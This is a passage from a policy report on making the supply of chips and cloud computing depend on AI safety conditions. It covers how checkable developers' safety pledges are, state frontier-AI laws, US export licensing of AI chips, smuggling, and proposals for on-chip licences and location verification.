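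The promises differ a great deal in how much an outsider can check.

| Promise | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Whether it exists, and since when | Whether staff follow it |
| Abandon a model whose risk is intolerable (Seoul) | Almost nothing | The company's own assessment of the risk |
| Guard unreleased weights (White House, 2023) | General descriptions of security | Actual defences and most thefts |
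| Report on a model's abilities and limits (White House, 2023) | Whether a report came out, and when | Tests the company left out |
| Hire an outside auditor (White House, 2026) | The auditor's name | What the auditor saw and found |
| Be able to shut models down (Paris) | A demonstration, if the company offers one | Whether it works on models in internal use |

Outsiders can most easily check whether a document exists. The promises that would do most to prevent a disaster, such as abandoning a dangerous model, are harder to check because they depend on information only the developer has.

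### How the companies scored

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to grade the companies, and covers all 16 signers of the 2023 White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They gave a company a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what it promised.

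The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. Companies that signed early also tended to do better.

The companies scored an average of only 17% for protecting model weights. The researchers asked whether each company described its cybersecurity for weights, had a programme to detect insider threats and limited access to the staff who needed it. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged only a little over 50%.

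The scores measure disclosure better than they measure safety, and they cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did. A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its defences secret. Some signers also had few models to protect. But a company could earn a point by describing something it was already doing before it signed, and nobody inspected its offices to check the description.

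Anyone designing a supply condition can learn from this weakness. Outside researchers could not tell whether most companies were protecting their weights, even with 480 judgements and hundreds of documents. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as compliance, fit each company's place in the supply chain and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

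### Promises that developers missed or weakened

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not go through separate tests in every country. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said testing before release was hard to put into practice.

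Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the customary safety report, which it published about three weeks later. Google said the first release was "experimental", but the public could already use the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google said it was honouring them. Much of the dispute was about what counts as a release.

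Other developers changed the promise itself. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody while competitors continued.

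OpenAI and Anthropic were making much the same argument as the DNA suppliers who feared losing customers to less careful firms. It is also the best argument for making supply depend on safety rules, because a chipmaker or cloud provider that serves several competitors could hold them all to the same rule. Developers would then not have to stop alone, although rivals with other suppliers could continue.

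Even without such a rule, developers sometimes hold back a model. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the September 2026 accord. But a hacking incident involving one of its AI systems and Hugging Face had already put the company under heavy public pressure.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned some of these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns,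 and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The company still writes its own framework, so it can limit its obligations by promising little. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to stop training, but it could not have ignored the promise while it remained in the framework.

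New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report a critical incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could provide a regular outside check on developers, which the 2023 and 2024 pledges lacked. How much they reveal will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and how independent they are of the companies that pay them.

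The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If the chance of getting caught were one in four, the expected fine would be $250,000, and the developer would save money by breaking any rule that cost more than that to follow, leaving aside lawsuits and bad publicity. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or roughly $137 million a day. A supplier that could credibly threaten to interrupt that compute for even a day would have far more leverage than the states do.

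### Rewriting a promise as a condition of supply

The Paris promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" gives a supplier nothing to enforce, because the developer decides when evaluation is appropriate. A cloud provider might replace it with the following clause, in which all the numbers are invented:

> Before a customer offers a model to anyone outside the company, including as a preview, it must give an approved evaluator 20 working days' access to the finished model. This applies to every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, wherever the training took place. The evaluator will send its report directly to the provider, with a digital fingerprint of the weight file it tested. The provider will run the model for outside users only if the fingerprints match, and will suspend the service within five days if they do not.

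Most parts of the clause close a gap in the earlier pledges. Mentioning previews prevents a dispute like the one over Gemini. Sending the report directly to the provider keeps the developer from editing it. The fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, changes if anyone alters even one of the model's numbers, so the developer cannot have one model tested and sell another.

Developers update their models often and compress them to run more cheaply. Either step changes the fingerprint, so the provider would need a rule for which changes require a new test. Exempting small changes would be risky, because a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards. Customers who encrypt their weights would also have to let trusted software on the server calculate the fingerprint.

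Someone must also approve the evaluators and decide which tests they run. The clause requires a test but sets no pass mark, so a developer could release a model even after a damning report. A pass mark would need an agreed limit on risk, which none of the four pledges provides. Even with a pass mark, the clause would not cover a model that the developer used only internally or moved to another provider. A chipmaker could not apply the clause directly, because it never handles the weight file.

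## Conditions attached to exports of AI chips

The United States already blocks exports of advanced AI chips to foreign buyers who do not accept its conditions. These conditions cover where the chips go, who uses them and how well the buyer guards them, and they have changed three times since January 2025. An exporter who deliberately breaks the rules can go to prison, a heavier penalty than state AI safety laws impose.

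### How a licence binds a foreign buyer

A company that wants to export a controlled chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. The company states the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it on conditions. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant makes an unusually good case. Under a "presumption of approval", it approves unless there is an unusually good case for refusing. For sales it considers low-risk, BIS grants licence exceptions, which let a seller ship without applying if the sale meets published terms.

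American law can cover a chip that has never been in the United States. BIS claims authority over any advanced AI chip made with certain American technology, software or factory equipment, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

A foreign buyer is usually out of reach of American courts, so BIS binds it mainly through the seller. Before shipping, the seller may have to obtain the buyer's signed promise not to pass the chips on or let barred users have them. If the buyer breaks the promise, the main threat it faces is losing future chips, because BIS can refuse it further licences or put it on the Entity List, which names organisations that suppliers may not serve without special permission. A seller who knowingly took part faces up to 20 years in prison.

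### Country groups and quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The most detailed set of conditions, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), never came into force. BIS issued it a week before President Biden left office, and companies were to start complying with most of it on 15 May 2025. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with different terms for three groups of countries.

The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, formed the most favoured group. Companies based there could buy chips for use within the group under a licence exception, after signing a one-time certificate. They promised not to pass the chips to companies based outside the group without permission, and not to rent them to such companies to train the most advanced closed models. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo faced a presumption of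 denial. Everyone else could buy chips up to a quota. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) compared the system to the rationing that the Allied Powers used in the First World War.

BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress equates 26.9 million TPP with 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, the limits for countries in the middle group were as follows.

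| Route | Limit, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 1,700 a year for each parent company |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 for each country over 2025–2027, or up to 100,000 if its government gave assurances |
| Approved data centres of a company from the middle group | 40,000 for each company in each country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Approved data centres of a company from the allied group | No fixed number, but at most 25% of the company's AI computing power outside the allied group and 7% in any one country there |

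Once a country had used up its quota of ordinary licences, BIS would refuse further applications. Small orders and chips for approved data centres did not count towards the quota. A company from the allied group that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 of them in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one country. American companies also had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States.

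### More chips for approved data centres

BIS called an approved buyer a "validated end user". This status was far more useful to a company in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates than a share of the national quota, but BIS attached demanding conditions to it.

Some conditions barred the buyer from having ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country and required it to report almost any investment from such a country. The buyer also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies.

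The security conditions banned windows in server rooms and required each site to have either guards patrolling day and night or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The buyer's computer security had to meet the standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The buyer also had to vet staff, track chips in transit and keep the weights of advanced models on dedicated machines.

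An approved buyer would report twice a year how many chips it had and where they were. It would keep records for five years and let BIS inspect them on site. A company from the middle group would also have to list its customers and show how it could verify that the chips had not left the country. BIS could withdraw a buyer's approved status if it breached the conditions.

These requirements went much further than the self-assessments and signed attestations that nanotechnology and DNA suppliers had relied on. Outside assessors would have checked the security of each site, and BIS could have compared a buyer's chip count with the seller's records. Because the requirements never took effect, there is no evidence of how many buyers would have accepted them or how well the checks would have worked.

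### Why the rule was rescinded

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Industry and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

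The allies had reason to complain, because only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group. Germany could buy freely, while its neighbour Poland, also a NATO ally, faced a quota. Burga notes that Poland had faced no American restrictions on AI chips before January 2025.

BIS said it would write a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule but gave no date, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The old text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that time which parts still applied. The older licence requirements for China, the Gulf states and several dozen other countries remained.

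### The approvals for the Gulf

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the same week that BIS abandoned the rule. His administration preferred to settle the terms for large chip sales with each government separately. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

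A GB300 has more than twice the processing power of an H100, so either approval would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's ordinary quota of 50,000 H100 equivalents for a whole country. A company with approved data centres could have bought more than that quota.

The Commerce Department said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish the licences, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the requirements are or whether any concern model safety. G42 had already made safety promises by signing the Seoul commitments, and the government could have required it to keep them as a condition of receiving the chips. The public announcement did not mention such a condition.

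### Selling to China under licence

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). BIS put the policy into effect in January 2026 with BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips up to about the level of the H200, it replaced the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review. To qualify for that review, an exporter must meet nine conditions:

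- It reports the chip's specifications and how many it has shipped to American customers.
- It shows that the sale will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American users.
- It keeps the total processing power shipped to China and Macau to no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product.
- It confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no barred party will have remote access to them.
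- It obtains a description of how the buyer checks its own customers.
- It lists any remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter verifies that the buyer will not transfer model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.
- It describes the physical security at the buyer's site.
- It has an independent American laboratory check every shipment.

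The laboratory tests a sample from each batch to make sure the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. It does not test the AI models that the buyer trains on them. It must be based in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first.

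The volume limit grows with sales to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped them a million H200s since the chip's launch, it could ship up to 500,000 to China. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country without approved data centres 50,000 chips of similar processing power over three years.

BIS also set weaker security requirements for Chinese buyers than the Diffusion Rule would have set for an approved data centre in a friendly country. The exporter has to describe the Chinese site's physical security, but BIS set no standard for guards or outside assessments. It can still refuse a licence if it finds the description unconvincing. In a statement released with the rule, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

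### What BIS added and dropped in November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the agency's regulations, including the quotas and the controls on model weights. It also introduced a licence requirement for sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

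BIS also closed a gap in its rules on renting chips. A data centre in any country now needs a licence if it uses advanced American chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

In the new document, BIS puts pressure on governments as well as companies, warning that it would consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. The changes are already in force, but BIS is taking comments until January 2027 and could still revise them. The January 2026 policy on sales to China remains in force.

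### How many conditions concern the safety of models

Neither the Diffusion Rule's 19 guidelines for approved data centres nor the nine conditions for sales to China require anyone to test an AI model for dangerous abilities. The conditions are grouped below by main subject.

| Subject | Approved data centres, 2025 | Sales to China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's record, ownership and foreign ties | 4 | 0 |
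| Number, location and movement of chips | 5 | 1 |
| Supply for American customers | 0 | 1 |
| Permitted users and uses | 3 | 4 |
| Security of sites, staff and data | 3 | 1 |
| Reporting, checks and penalties | 4 | 2 |
| Testing or safeguards of AI models | 0 | 0 |

Some of the security conditions, such as guarding model weights, would also have helped safety. The Diffusion Rule also made approved buyers responsible for ensuring that their chips did not support human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance.

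In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, a danger that safety tests look for. It tried to limit the chips and the most advanced closed models to trusted recipients. But the guidelines explicitly left approved companies free to publish model weights. A company could have met all 19 guidelines, trained a model that helped users make such a weapon, and put it online for anyone to download.

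A safety condition would fit easily into this kind of licence. BIS already planned to require an annual security certificate from an outside assessor, and it could also have required an annual report on model tests. The government would have to argue that the tests served national security or foreign policy, the main purposes of export control law. The preamble already contained much of that argument.

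A harder problem is that a safety condition on exports would not cover the domestic data centres of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, because American developers do not need an export licence to buy chips for use at home. The condition could cover their data centres abroad, but the companies could avoid it by doing the relevant training in the United States.

### Smuggled chips

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter chip controls, puts the number of advanced chips diverted to China in 2024 at 140,000, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. A 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the same central estimate, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The think tank had no direct count, so it inferred the total from reported smuggling cases and other indirect evidence.

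The dollar value implies a price of about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, well above the $25,000 that an H100 normally costs. The difference could come from smugglers' mark-ups or from including the price of the servers that hold the chips.

Small orders could have become an easy route for smugglers under the Diffusion Rule. BIS would have relied on buyers' statements that they had not exceeded the annual limit of 1,700 chips. Burga says a smuggler can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars. With 83 such companies, each posing as an independent business, a smuggler could have imported 140,000 chips in a year without a licence. He proposes a limit of 200 chips for the riskier countries, which would raise the number of companies needed to 700. Buyers could still get up to 1,700 chips if the chips had approved security features, such as a way to check their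 location.

After BIS abandoned the rule, smugglers did not need shell companies to stay under a quota. Until November 2026, a seller could ship any number of advanced chips to a Malaysian or Singaporean company without a licence, unless the seller knew or had reason to know that the chips were going to a barred user.

### Prosecutions and inspections

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A Texas businessman and his firm pleaded guilty. At $25,000 each, $160 million would buy 6,400 chips, less than 5% of the central estimate for diversion in 2024. On the day of the Justice Department's announcement, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

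Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, and alleged that the group had set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If the allegation is true, counting machines is not enough to confirm that the chips are still there, and inspectors would need to check serial numbers or see the machines running.

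BIS has had few people to make such visits. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, which contains four of the five countries BIS later singled out for diversion risk. The number of sites that officer would have had to check is not public. If there were 200 and the officer visited two a week, checking them all once would take about two years, long enough for a buyer to use the chips and resell them.

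BIS also has more paperwork. It expected the January 2026 rule alone to bring in 100 more licence applications a year, and Burga describes the agency as chronically underfunded and understaffed. In November 2026 it responded in part by requiring data centres and exporters to investigate their customers more thoroughly. This means many more people check customers, but they work for companies that profit from the sales.

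The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows how long doubts about a buyer can last. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the company is suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of the government's investigation and that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it.

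### Chinese chips as an outside option

Critics of strict export conditions argue that they push buyers towards Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Burga partly agrees, writing that broad restrictions make American firms less competitive, create room for foreign rivals and encourage customers to design products without American parts. The United States would then lose its influence over those customers, including any chance of asking them to follow safety rules.

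So far, Chinese suppliers have been too small to replace Nvidia. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped roughly 130,000 H100 equivalents, about 3% of AI chip shipments, while Nvidia shipped about 22 times as much. Huawei also has trouble expanding, because its manufacturers cannot buy EUV lithography machines and foreign companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Demand inside China is high, so Huawei has few chips to spare for large customers elsewhere.

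American officials may still have underestimated Huawei. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If the shipment estimate is right, Huawei delivered the equivalent of 130,000 H100s in the last three months of the year, which would have taken more than 130,000 chips because each is weaker than an H100. Some of those chips may have contained parts stockpiled earlier, so shipments could have exceeded production.

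The United States has also tried to make Huawei's chips less attractive. On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned companies in guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. In the model from the first section, this warning lowers the value of the outside option (A), so a buyer has more reason to accept American conditions. The warning works best on companies that also depend on American suppliers or customers.

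In 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some of the chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A company under this pressure had reason not to buy the chips even if it was willing to accept every American condition, so a US refusal to sell them would have little effect on it.

Chinese developers can also use smuggled American chips. If 140,000 reached China in 2024, that year's total was slightly more than Huawei's estimated shipments in the last quarter of 2025. Stopping the smuggling would make American conditions harder to avoid, but it would also give Chinese companies another reason to invest in domestic chips.

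Conditions do not always drive customers away. In 2016 BIS exempted some sensitive data from export controls if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Burga reports that all the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard and advertise the fact. Encryption was a mature technology that many customers wanted anyway, and companies that met the standard did not need a licence. A foreign AI developer would probably accept a safety condition more readily if it came with a similar benefit, such as faster approval or a larger quota.

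## Chips that need a renewed licence to keep working

The United States enforces its export conditions mainly by threatening to withhold later shipments, which does little to deter a smuggler who never planned to order again. Some researchers have therefore proposed building the condition into the chip, which would stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a digital licence. Such licences are still only a proposal for AI chips, but software that estimates a chip's location is already in use.

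### How an on-chip licence would work

An early design appears in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that also estimated how many chips smugglers had taken to China. It resembles a software subscription that the customer has to keep renewing. With some details filled in from standard cryptography, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a security module into the chip. The module holds a secret key unique to that chip, and the public key of whoever will issue licences, either the manufacturer or a regulator.
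2. The issuer sends the owner a licence, a short message that names the chip and sets a limit, such as an expiry date. The issuer signs it with a private key. The module can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the private key.
3. While the chip runs, the module checks that the licence is genuine, belongs to this chip and has not expired. It also checks that the firmware, the chip's built-in control software, is up to date.
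4. Before the licence runs out, the owner applies for another. The issuer first checks whether the owner has kept the conditions, for example by asking for an inspection report or proof of the chip's location.
5. If the issuer refuses, the licence lapses and the module slows the chip down or stops it.

A licence that expires on a set date requires a clock that the owner cannot turn back. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a licence that instead covers a certain number of operations, which the chip uses up as it computes. The chip can then run without an internet connection, and the owner knows in advance how much computing the licence allows.

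Licences of 30 days would give the issuer several chances to interrupt a large training run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. The owner would have to renew the licences four times before the run finished. The issuer would have much the same power as a cloud provider that can close an account.

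The issuer could make renewal depend on any condition it could check, including a safety test. CNAS focused mainly on export controls, but it also suggested using the hardware to verify developers' reports of large training runs. In October 2023 BIS asked for ideas on designing chips that could "limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", and said it might exempt such chips from some controls. One idea is to cap how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Buyers could still use the chips for other demanding work, but could not link enough of them to train a frontier model.

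### Location from the delay of a signal

To check a chip's location, a server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the signal has had time to go to the chip and back, so the distance d in kilometres satisfies

d ≤ 300 × t ÷ 2 = 150t.

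Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip in a Malaysian data centre and receives a reply 4 milliseconds later. The chip must be at most 600 kilometres away. Sanya, on China's southern island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip cannot be in Sanya or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther still.

A slow reply proves much less. If the same chip answered after 20 milliseconds, it could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of the server, an area that includes both Malaysia and Hong Kong. Replies are slowed because light travels about a third more slowly in glass fibre than in a vacuum, cables take detours, and equipment along the way adds delays. The server therefore has to be close to the chip, especially if the chip is near a border. A chip in a data centre 100 kilometres from China would have to answer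 a server next door in less than 0.67 milliseconds to prove it was outside the country.

A smuggler cannot pass the test by relaying messages to a distant chip, because the relay adds delay. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could put it in a computer in Malaysia, which would then answer for a chip in China. The test also doesn't show who is using the chip over the network or what they are computing. If a chip stops answering, it may be in China, broken or unplugged, and somebody has to go and look. With an on-chip licence, the issuer could refuse to renew it until the owner explained why the chip had stopped answering.

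### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious design would let a chip prove that the training run itself follows certain rules, or enforce those rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025) call this technology "flexHEG" in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a report for the British research agency ARIA. Each device would contain an AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" inside a casing designed to resist tampering. The processor would let outsiders verify claims about the chip's past and future behaviour.

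Suppose several governments agreed that nobody should train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without an outside test for dangerous abilities. The guarantee processors would count the operations in a run. Near the limit, they would check for a test report signed by an approved evaluator and stop the chips from continuing the run until they received one. A milder version would let the run continue but keep a signed record for inspectors. In either case, the developer would not have to show anyone its code or data.

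This proposal comes closest of all the hardware proposals to making supply depend on safety, because the rule would govern how the developer trained its model. But the processor could confirm only that an evaluator had signed the report, not that the test was sound. It would also need a reliable way to detect when a developer had split a large training run into several smaller ones.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

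Many of the technologies these chips need are already on the market. iPhones refuse unauthorised applications, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The hard part is combining these technologies in an AI chip so that they withstand an owner who tries to defeat them. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that this would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. If they had started at once, they would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028.

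| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Check that a chip runs approved firmware | On shipped chips |
| Remote switching of particular chip features | Some firms offer it |
| Estimate of a chip's country from signal delay | Nvidia showed customers a prototype, then released it |
| Licence that stops an entire AI chip | Proposed, though the main parts exist |
| Cap on high-speed links between chips | Proposed |
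| Guarantee processor in a tamper-resistant casing | Proposed, with open-source designs to build on |

Nvidia's location software, now called Fleet Intelligence, began as an optional service for monitoring chip health. According to TechInformed, customers install a small program that reports on each chip and estimates which country it is in by measuring how long signals take to reach Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said at the time that neither it nor anyone else could use the software to disable a chip. "There is no kill switch," the company told CNBC, in a report that Vietnam Star reposted.

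On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the records feed into BIS audits and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after shipment. A private company is therefore setting conditions on supply that continue after delivery. But the software cannot stop a chip, so Nvidia can punish a customer only by withholding something else, such as future orders.

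The software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each were as powerful as three H100s, their combined computing power would be only about a tenth of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The new requirement will raise that share, but it does not apply to American cloud companies or to developers that own their chips.

Older chips also give weaker evidence. Newer ones can sign a report with a key inside the hardware, which makes the report hard to fake. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* lists this feature only for Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200, including any H200s that BIS licenses for China, belong to the previous generation, Hopper.

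### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, so that officials could tell whether anyone had diverted them.

The mechanism could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a location signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose, and any one of these would be enough. The choice matters because a company's statement would add little to the promises that exporters already collect from buyers.

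In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections. An owner who knows the date can have the right machines in place. The objection is sound, since CNAS describes a case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

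The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. Nvidia's decision to impose its own location software undercuts the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for country-level checks on recent chips.

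The bill's prospects improved in November 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that lawmakers and advocates thought chip legislation more likely to pass after allegations that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but by 4 December its leaders had not released the final text. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in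 chip sales* (2026) that there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

The committee's version of the bill would not create an on-chip licence, so officials could learn that a chip had gone to China but could not stop it from working. Like the existing export conditions, the bill concerns security and not the safety of models.

### Owners who tamper with their chips

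A chip's owner can take it apart in private, with as much time and equipment as they can afford. CNAS acknowledges that makers of commercial security modules do not usually design them to resist a wealthy attacker with physical access to the hardware. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to attack a flexHEG system: interfering with its manufacture, moving chips to a secret data centre and altering them there, or secretly altering chips in a known data centre.

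Proponents reply that an attacker would have to do this thousands of times to train a large model. Suppose it costs $5,000 to free one chip, and the process ruins one chip in five. An attacker who wants 20,000 working H100s must then buy 25,000 and spend $750 million instead of $500 million. That might deter a company, but probably not a government that badly wanted the chips. The argument also fails if the attacker finds a flaw in the firmware or steals the issuer's private key, because either could free every chip at almost no extra cost. An issuer can require owners to install a repair before it renews their licences, but an owner who has already disabled the module no longer needs a renewal.

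CNAS proposes first making chips tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves a permanent mark, and inspecting them. Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample. If an owner had altered 1,000 of the 20,000 chips in a data centre, a sample of 60 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. The location check would also help, because an owner who moved the altered chips out before an inspection would have to explain why those chips had stopped responding.

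This combination works for an owner who wants to appear compliant, but does little against one who openly turns inspectors away. CNAS wants "tamper-proof" chips for that case, which would withstand the attack itself but are much harder to build. Until they exist, an on-chip licence is better suited to a cloud company in Malaysia than to a hostile state.

### Who would control the switch

A licence system would also create new risks for honest users. If attackers or a technical fault took the issuer offline for long enough, chips around the world would stop as their licences ran out. Longer licences would give the issuer more time to recover, but would also let rule-breakers keep using their chips for longer.

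CNAS cites the Clipper chip as an example of what to avoid. The US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted it as a security device, but it contained a back door that let officials read private data. An on-chip licence does not need a back door, because the module only has to check whether the licence is valid. Foreign buyers would still have to trust that the designers had added nothing else. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest an open international review in which designers would justify every choice, since a choice that hid a weakness would be hard to defend.

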